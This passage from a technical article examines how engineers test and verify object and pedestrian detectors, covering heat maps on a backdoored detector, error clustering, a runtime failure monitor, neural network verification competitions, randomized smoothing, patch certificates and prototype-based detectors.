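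Hogan made heat maps by dividing the area around each box into small regions and hiding different combinations of them. On photographs with the marker, the warmest point of the biased detector's map lay on the marker in 92% of cases. A stricter test required the most important region to overlap the marker with an IoU of at least 0.5. The maps met this requirement for 70% of medium and large boxes, but only 52% of boxes less than 27 pixels across.

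The 92% is hard to interpret because the marker was always at the centre of the box. A map that was warmest near the centre would also score well, and Hogan does not give the same figure for the unbiased detector. In one example, though, the two detectors' maps differed as expected, with the biased detector's map warmest on the marker and the unbiased detector's highlighting the front bumper and roof.

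The test shows that these maps can confirm a suspected shortcut in a detector, but not that they can reveal an unsuspected one. Hogan knew about the marker and used images that contained it. Ordinary testing had already shown a problem, because the biased detector's loss diverged on unmarked validation photographs.

### Why explaining more photographs may not help

Suppose f(x) is a detector's confidence that there is a person at a certain place in image x. Someone adds a small circuit T, which outputs 1 if a particular sticker is visible and 0 otherwise, and changes the confidence to

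g(x) = f(x) × (1 − T(x)).

If the sticker is visible, the confidence drops to zero and the detector misses the person. In every other image T is 0, so g and f are equal. If T also stays at 0 when the image changes slightly or when a mask hides part of it, the two detectors have the same gradients and give the same results under every mask, so their heat maps are identical. An engineer therefore can't learn about the sticker from heat maps of photographs without it, however many they examine.

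The same applies to natural failures, such as failing to detect people who wear reflective strips. If the engineer has photographs of such people, running the detector on them reveals the failure without an interpretability tool. A heat map can then help the engineer investigate the cause.

Hogan's experiment includes an apparent exception. When he removed the marker and asked why the biased detector had not found a car, the map highlighted the place where the marker would have been. He could interpret this because he knew about the marker. Someone who didn't know about it would have seen a highlighted patch in the middle of a car and might have concluded that the detector relied on the roof.

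The argument has limits, because T's weights are in the detector's file and someone might find the circuit by reading them or by synthesising images that activate it, though neither is guaranteed to work. Real trojans may also disturb the rest of the network. Caricatures flagged all six of Denain and Steinhardt's trojans using only ordinary photographs, although this showed that the networks were abnormal without showing what would trigger the failure.

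### Sorting a detector's errors into groups

A team that has thousands of annotated photographs can at least look for patterns in the errors it already knows about. Domino (2022) is one method for finding such systematic errors. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to detectors of cars, dogs, chairs and people.

VISLIX represents each false alarm or missed object, together with its surroundings, as a list of numbers, and groups errors with similar lists. A language model then queries an image-reading model for details of each error, including the weather, the lighting and anything blocking the view. The language model uses these details to generate a possible cause for each error and a short description of each group. In one group, for instance, the car detector had mostly mistaken buses for cars.

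The method avoids the main weakness of reporting miss rates separately for children or for people at night, which is that someone has to think of the groups beforehand. It can also expose mistakes in the data. When the researchers adapted it to a bird classifier, one group consisted of towhees, land birds that the dataset had wrongly labelled as waterbirds.

Experts agreed with 65% of the group descriptions, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. This measures plausibility, so it is weak evidence that the suggested causes are right. A retraining experiment is more informative. Yan and colleagues chose eight groups of errors from the person detector and trained it for one more pass on different selections of photographs:

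| Extra training | AP (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 60.9 | 79.9 |
| Original training photographs | 72.7 | 60.7 | 77.8 |
| Photographs resembling the eight groups | 78.8 | 63.0 | 83.3 |
| Photographs matching the groups' descriptions | 78.5 | 65.5 | 82.7 |

Photographs chosen using only the written descriptions helped about as much as those chosen by visual similarity, so the descriptions must contain useful information about the errors. They may still be wrong about the cause. For example, a description might give poor light as the cause of misses that are due to unusual postures. Photographs matching that description could still help if they contained such postures.

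Grouping cannot reveal a failure that never occurs in the annotated photographs. Casper and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that study errors in a test set and add that these methods cannot discover harmful new combinations of features.

### Rejecting images while the detector is running

Another approach is to accept that some failures will remain unknown and try to notice them as they happen. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts, for each image, whether the detector YOLOv8 has missed anyone. If it predicts a miss, the monitor rejects the image, and a car might then slow down or a robot might call a human operator.

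The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It turns each into a list of 64 numbers and accepts the image if the two lists are similar enough. The researchers trained it on COCO photographs of people, labelled "safe" if YOLOv8 had found everyone and "unsafe" if it had missed anyone. Two unrelated lists would almost never be similar enough to pass, so the monitor should in principle reject images that either network handles badly.

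YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in COCO's validation photographs and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted. With methods that only flag unfamiliar images, the figure was about 65%, probably because the detector misses many people in ordinary photographs.

The researchers set the monitor to a false-positive rate of 5%, which means that it wrongly rejects about 5% of the safe images. It also rejects unsafe ones, so the total share is higher. If half of all images were unsafe and the monitor caught 70% of them, for example, it would reject 2.5% + 35% = 37.5% of all images. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch do not report the actual share, but their results set a minimum for the share of people in the rejected images. Let a be the share of people who are in accepted images. The detector finds 84.5% of them, and this cannot exceed the 64.3% of people that it finds in total:

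0.845 × a ≤ 0.643, so a ≤ 0.76.

The rejected images must therefore contain at least 24% of the people, or about 2,600 of the 10,777 in the test. This minimum assumes that the detector finds nobody in the rejected images. If it finds half of the people in them, the rejected images contain 59% of all the people. The monitor does not help the detector find anyone, so its benefit depends on what the car or robot does with the rejected images. A car that braked for each of them might be impossible to drive.

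The detector still misses 15.5% of the people in images that the monitor accepts, and far more when the images differ from the training photographs. The researchers tested the monitor on six collections of such images, including sketches, cartoons and pictures taken in bad weather. Average recall rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector missed about two-thirds of the people in accepted images. In bad weather, the most relevant case for a car, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict the study's conclusion that recall also reaches 85% on new kinds of images.

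Unlike the other methods, the monitor can react to a new image without anyone having listed the failure or collected examples of it. But it learned from failures in ordinary photographs, and nobody has shown that it would detect a trojan. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did not test it against deliberate attacks, and they warn that someone could design an image that fools both YOLOv8 and DINO.

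## What can be proved about a detector

A monitor gives no guarantee about the images it accepts, but a proof can give one for a set of images, provided the set is described exactly. A verification problem has three parts: a set of allowed inputs, a network with fixed parameters, and a property that the output must have for every input in the set. For the street photograph, the set contains every version in which each colour value is within 2 steps of the original, and the property is that the detector still draws a box around the woman. A proof would show that the worst-case error for these changes to the photograph is zero.

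### Working out bounds by hand

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with the range of values it could take. Take a tiny network with two inputs that computes

z = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), y = 1.5z − 0.2.

Suppose that x₁ can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, x₂ can be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and the property to prove is that y is positive.

- 2x₁ lies between 0.90 and 1.10, and 3x₂ between 0.45 and 0.75.
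- Their difference is at least 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and at most 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. ReLU changes nothing here, so z has the same range.
- y is at least 1.5 × 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.025 and at most 1.5 × 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.775.

So y is positive for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs. If each input may vary by 0.06 instead of 0.05, the lower bound drops to −0.05. In this case the property really is false, because x₁ = 0.44 and x₂ = 0.26 give y = −0.05.

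A negative lower bound does not always mean that the property is false. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0.1. But interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each term, from 0 to 1, and loses the fact that both terms depend on the same x. It allows the first term to be 0 while the second is 1, and returns a range from −0.9 to 1.1. The property is true, but this method cannot prove it. In a detector, thousands of units share the same pixels, so this kind of slack builds up from layer to layer.

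### Tighter bounds and what they cost

A better method, CROWN, bounds each unit by straight lines instead of by two fixed numbers, which lets shared inputs cancel. Let x in the last example run from −1 to 1. ReLU(x) then lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2. The difference between the two ReLU terms is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 and at least −0.5, so y lies between −0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic would again give the wider range of −0.9 to 1.1, but even the narrower range does not prove that y is positive.

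The verifier can complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is negative, both terms are 0. If x is positive, both equal x and cancel. In either case, y is 0.1. This method is called branch and bound. Each split fixes one unit as on or off, so a network with n undecided units may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method can be fast in every case, because such a method would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

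*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test problem that shows why verifying a network is hard. The problem turns logic puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition "a or b or not c", for example, can become the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Further units rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes all the conditions hold has solved the puzzle, and such puzzles are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

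A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances. Three verifiers solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Verifiers have also become much faster on an older test of 186 problems about small networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes for each.

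### What a box adds

For a classifier, the property to be proved is usually that the right category's score stays above all the others, which requires only subtracting scores. A detector also has to put its box in roughly the right place, and the measure of this, intersection over union (IoU), is harder to bound because it involves multiplication and division.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into two steps. An existing verifier first finds a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. A second program then finds the lowest IoU that a box within those ranges can have with the annotated box.

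Suppose the detector's box matches the annotation exactly, measures 100 × 200 pixels, and each of its four sides may move by up to 10 pixels. In the worst case, all four sides move inwards, the box shrinks to 80 × 180 = 14,400 pixels, and the IoU is 14,400/20,000 = 0.72. If all four sides move outwards, the IoU is 20,000/26,400 = 0.76. The box therefore still counts as correct under the usual limit of 0.5. For a distant person whose box measures 25 × 60 pixels, the same movement could reduce the IoU to 0.13.

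Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a much looser lower bound on the IoU for the larger box. The overlap lies between 14,400 and 20,000 pixels, and the area of the moved box between 14,400 and 26,400. The combined area is then at most 20,000 + 26,400 − 14,400 = 32,000, so the IoU is at least 14,400/32,000 = 0.45. No box can reach this bound, because it would have to be as large and as small as possible at the same time.

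Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by proving that IoU always rises as a coordinate moves towards its annotated value. The worst box must therefore have every coordinate at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check. (If the ranges are so wide that opposite sides could meet, the worst IoU is simply 0.)

They tested this on a network that finds a runway in images of 256 × 256 pixels, taken from a simulated landing approach. The table gives the percentage of boxes that they proved would keep an IoU of at least 0.5 when every colour value may change independently, with CROWN supplying the coordinate ranges:

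| Largest change per value | Ordinary interval arithmetic for the IoU | Exact worst case for the IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0 | 27.8 |

When they used plain interval propagation for the network itself, they could not certify a single box.

These changes are tiny. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The proofs cover larger changes if all the pixels brighten by the same amount, because then only one number varies. With a brightness change of 0.008, or about two steps, 66.7% of the boxes were still provably correct. Boxes were less stable when the aircraft was far from the runway, a useful finding for an engineer that testing on unaltered images might have missed.

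The network is also much simpler than a person detector. It has six layers and always returns exactly one box, so it can't leave the runway without a box or add extra boxes. Cohen and colleagues leave non-maximum suppression and the YOLO family to future work.

### The YOLO benchmark

The verification competition includes a set of problems closer to person detection. Its designers replaced the backbone of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained the resulting detector on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. The competition's organisers run every team's verifier on the same networks, on hardware of equal cost, and award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

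The detector takes an image of 52 × 52 pixels, divides it into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each. In each of the 72 problems, the verifier has to prove that, whatever the permitted change to the image, at least one sufficiently confident box still predicts the same object. Kaulen and colleagues report these results:

| Verifier | Problems proved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| NNV | 71 |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 |
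| NeuralSAT | 52 |
| PyRAT | 40 |

No verifier found a counterexample to any of them.

NNV's 71 needs some caution because NNV has both exact methods and a statistical mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the results list both kinds of answer as "verified". On another set of 200 problems, about classifying small images, NNV reported 190 as verified while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding, they penalised NNV for exactly 19. The 61 problems that α,β-CROWN proved are therefore a safer measure of what verifiers could do in 2025.

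The property is also weaker than it may sound. It concerns the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression. It also does not limit false alarms, so a detector that drew confident boxes of every class all over every image would satisfy it.

The benchmark has not grown since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists 72 problems on one network, with an average time limit of five minutes. α,β-CROWN won overall again, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

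Detectors in use are much larger than the ones in these experiments:

| Detector | Colour values in the image | Candidate boxes |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO benchmark | 8,112 | 845 |
| Runway network of Cohen and colleagues | 196,608 | 1 |
| YOLO26 | 1,228,800 | 8,400 |

The difficulty of a proof depends at least as much on how many pixels may change, and by how much, as on the network's size. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about the image classifier VGG-16, proving 17 properties and refuting one. VGG-16 has more than twice as many parameters as the largest YOLO26 model, but some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

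Another set of problems, from Collins Aerospace, uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, which is closer to the scale of YOLO26. Both verifiers that attempted the set found counterexamples to all six properties. These results show that verifiers can find failures in a network of that size, but they include no successful proofs.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program and may contain errors. To look for them, the α,β-CROWN team built 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample that makes the property to be proved false. Their own verifier found all 50 counterexamples, but two other verifiers reported some of the false properties as proved, NeuralSAT in 12 cases and CORA in 18. An engineer who relied on such a result would believe a detector had been proved safe when there was an image on which it failed.

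Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the detector rounds after every operation, and different processors may round differently. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that made a network fail on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues responded by checking every counterexample in one fixed software environment. They accept that this makes the scoring repeatable but does not settle which answer is right in borderline cases. A car maker would have to check that the proof applies to the processor in the car.

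The competition organisers would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. A mistake in the verifier would then matter less, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

### Guarantees from random noise

Another approach works with full-sized detectors because it does not analyse the network's layers. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes median smoothing, which adds random noise to each of 2,000 copies of the image, runs the detector on every copy, and uses the median of each box coordinate as the final answer.

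The guarantee covers any change to the image whose size is below 0.36. Size here means the L2 norm: square the change in every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a change of 0.36 shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by 0.36/0.25 = 1.44 standard deviations. If Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations, then the median after the change must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

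Φ(−1.44) = 7.5% and Φ(1.44) = 92.5%.

Suppose the left edge of the woman's box falls left of pixel 208 in 7.5% of the noisy copies, and left of pixel 221 in 92.5% of them. Then no permitted change can move the median left edge outside pixels 208 to 221. Doing the same for the other three sides gives a range for the whole box, and the program finds the worst IoU by checking 16 boxes as before. The class label must also stay the same.

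The program estimates the percentiles from only 2,000 copies, so it allows for sampling error by taking slightly more extreme values, roughly the 100th from each end instead of the 150th. Each bound is then correct with 99.999% confidence. The remaining 0.001% is the chance that the random noise was unrepresentative, not the share of attacks that succeed.

The boxes are hard to combine because a detector returns a list whose length and order can change from copy to copy. The third box may be the woman in one copy and the van in another, and a median of the two would be meaningless. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by class and by their position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort them by location. They also run a program that removes much of the noise from each copy before passing it to the detector.

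The guarantee holds, but it is weak. On COCO, the original YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.7% at an IoU of 0.5. Smoothing reduced this to about 32% on ordinary images, and the certified AP, which is the lowest AP that any permitted change could cause, was about 4.2%. With Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv3, the certified AP was 1.5%. These figures cover all of COCO's classes, not just people.

The smoothed detector may be more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it, recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certified bound is probably loose, although a stronger attack might have done more damage.

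Smoothing is also slow. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so a car would have to use that one, which runs the network 2,000 times per image. At 10 milliseconds a run, each image would take 20 seconds.

A change of 0.36 is also small when spread over many pixels. Across the 7,500 colour values in a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, it allows an average change of 0.36/√7,500 = 0.004 per value, or about one step out of 255. A printed patch that hides a person from a detector changes the pixels far more than this, so the certificate does not cover it.

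### Guarantees against patches

A guarantee against patches must cover any change within a small area. Chiang and colleagues leave this to future work and point to a method that Levine and Feizi proposed for classifiers in 2020. That method classifies one narrow part of the image at a time, such as a vertical band, and outputs the category chosen most often.

In an image 640 pixels wide, a band 20 pixels wide can start at any of 640 positions if it wraps around the edge. A patch 50 pixels wide touches at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 of these bands. It can therefore change at most 69 votes, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 138, whatever is printed on it.

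A band 20 pixels wide shows too little of a person for a detector to draw a box, but the same reasoning works if the program instead hides one square at a time and keeps the rest. Suppose an attacker can place one 50 × 50 patch anywhere in the street photograph. The program makes 144 copies of the photograph, each with a different 100 × 100 square blacked out, using 12 positions across and 12 down. Wherever the patch is, at least one black square covers all of it. The program reports a person if the detector finds one in any copy.

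To obtain the certificate, the engineer runs the detector on the 144 copies of the original photograph. If it finds the woman in all of them, no patch can hide her, because an attacked photograph with the patch blacked out is identical to the original with the same square blacked out, and the detector has already found her in that image. This argument covers all 10^18,000 possible patches beside her. It also covers any trojan whose trigger fits inside the patch, because it does not depend on how the weakness arose.

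The detector now has to run 144 times per image, and a false alarm in any copy counts as a false alarm for the whole image. Smaller black squares would hide less of the woman but require more copies, 2,916 if the squares were 60 × 60 pixels. The guarantee also fails for anyone up to 50 pixels tall in the image, because one of the black squares hides them completely. No other method could help, since the patch itself could cover them. The certificate also doesn't cover two patches, or one larger patch.

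### Nobody has defined "person"

All these proofs start from a photograph in which somebody has already marked the people. Engineers would like to prove that the detector draws a box around every person in every image, but that would require a formal definition, in terms of pixel values, of which images contain a person and where. Nobody has written one. A practical program that implemented such a definition would be a perfect person detector, making a trained network unnecessary.

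The collision-avoidance networks do not have this problem because their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. Engineers can write down a dangerous situation as a range of values for those inputs and state what advice the network should give. They cannot define "person ahead" this way for a photograph, because no pixel value indicates on its own whether a person is there.

Proofs about images therefore cover small changes around particular photographs. In one set of competition problems, classifiers recognise objects indoors while the camera moves, and the permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers a hundredth of a millimetre in about a millionth of a second.

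Many such proofs together give only statistical evidence about other photographs. If an engineer picks 3,000 photographs at random and proves the property for 2,940 of them, the engineer can reasonably expect a similar proof to succeed for about 98% of future photographs from the same source.

Verification can cover more varied images if a second network generates them. In another set of competition problems, a generator produces images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for its distance and four for other aspects of the scene. The verifier must determine whether a network estimates the distance correctly for every image the generator can make within given ranges of those numbers. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 21 problems, proving 9 properties and refuting 12. The images measured at most 64 × 64 pixels.

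A generator could produce images of pedestrians from numbers that set posture, clothing and lighting. A proof over ranges of those numbers would cover a woman as she walks, instead of a single photograph of her. But the generator, like the detector, would have learned from photographs. If none of them showed anyone in reflective strips, the proof would leave such people out, and people might not notice the gap.

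### Detectors built around prototypes

Some researchers have tried to change the detector so that engineers can state requirements about its parts. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) presents such a pedestrian detector, CSPP. It is based on CSP, an existing detector that marks each person's centre and estimates their height. For every position on a grid, CSPP's inner layers produce a list of 256 numbers describing that part of the image. CSPP compares this list with a few learned reference lists, called prototypes.

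If d is the distance between the two lists, their similarity is

s = log((d + 1)/(d + 0.0001)).

A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.40, and a distance of 1 gives 0.69. The detector takes a weighted sum of the similarities to all the prototypes and marks a person where the sum is high enough. During training, extra terms in the loss pull the lists at the centres of people towards the prototypes and push the lists for the background away.

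This design lets an engineer trace each detection to its distance from the prototypes. Feifel and colleagues wrote six requirements and linked each to the parameters and code responsible for it. For example, confidence scores must come from an interpretable process, and the prototypes' contributions must add up linearly.

The design did not make the detector noticeably worse. On the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, CSPP had a log-average miss rate of 13.8% with four prototypes and 14.7% with one. A simplified CSP without prototypes had 14.9% according to the results table, though the text gives 15.5%. The full CSP, which has features that CSPP lacks, did better at 11.0%.

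There is much less evidence on safety. Feifel and colleagues plotted the lists from 16 images and found that those for correctly detected people clustered around the prototypes, while those for missed people and false alarms lay between these clusters and the background. This could help an engineer find groups of similar errors. But the study did not show that CSPP fails less often in dangerous situations, or that anyone used the prototypes to predict a failure. Feifel and colleagues call for measurable evidence from tests based on the requirements.

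The requirements also concern how the detector is organised, not which people it must find, and none of them covers children, hidden legs or darkness. Each prototype in this version is a reference point for the centre of a pedestrian and does not stand for a body part. A reader cannot interpret its 256 numbers. The layers that produce the lists remain as hard to interpret as before, which Feifel and colleagues accept as a reasonable limit.

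One can prove from the formula that any list within 0.1 of a prototype has a similarity of at least 2.39, but this proof does not cover how the detector turns a photograph into a list. To conclude that the detector will find a man in a wheelchair, one would also have to prove that every picture of such a man produces a list close to a prototype, which again requires a definition of "every picture of such a man".

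Feifel's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, goes further by naming the reference points. The detector learns a separate one for each of several concepts, such as body parts, and its detections depend on how closely parts of the image match them. An engineer could then require, for example, that a clearly visible head and torso always lead to a detection. Feifel reports that this structure also helped the network cope with new kinds of images. He trained it on annotated computer-generated images and unannotated real ones, and it adapted successfully to real streets.

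Named parts make requirements easier to write and test. Using them is also more direct than searching a trained network for units that match a phrase, as SemanticLens does. But "head", like "person", has no formal definition in pixels, and the network learns what counts as a head from its training images. A head under a large hood might not match what it learned, so the engineer would still need to test such cases.

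### Evidence for safety standards

Feifel explains that two standards for road vehicles cover different risks. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers risks that arise because a system is not good enough for its task, as when a detector runs exactly as programmed and still misses a pedestrian. To illustrate the second kind, he added speckled noise to a street image. A leading pedestrian detector then missed the person directly in front of the car, although nothing in it had broken.

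Aviation software follows a stricter standard, DO-178C, which requires engineers to break each broad requirement into detailed ones and link every detailed requirement to the code that meets it. Feifel and colleagues modelled their six requirements on this approach. It is difficult to apply to an ordinary detector because no one can link a particular weight to a requirement.

Recent work on ISO 21448 proposes a structured safety argument, in which a manufacturer states why a system is safe enough and supports each step with evidence that others can check. A certificate for small changes in brightness could support the step about lighting, and miss rates for nearby pedestrians could support the step about emergency braking. Feifel notes that it is still unclear how to apply ISO 21448 to tasks such as pedestrian detection, and that no safety argument for automated driving is widely accepted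 yet.
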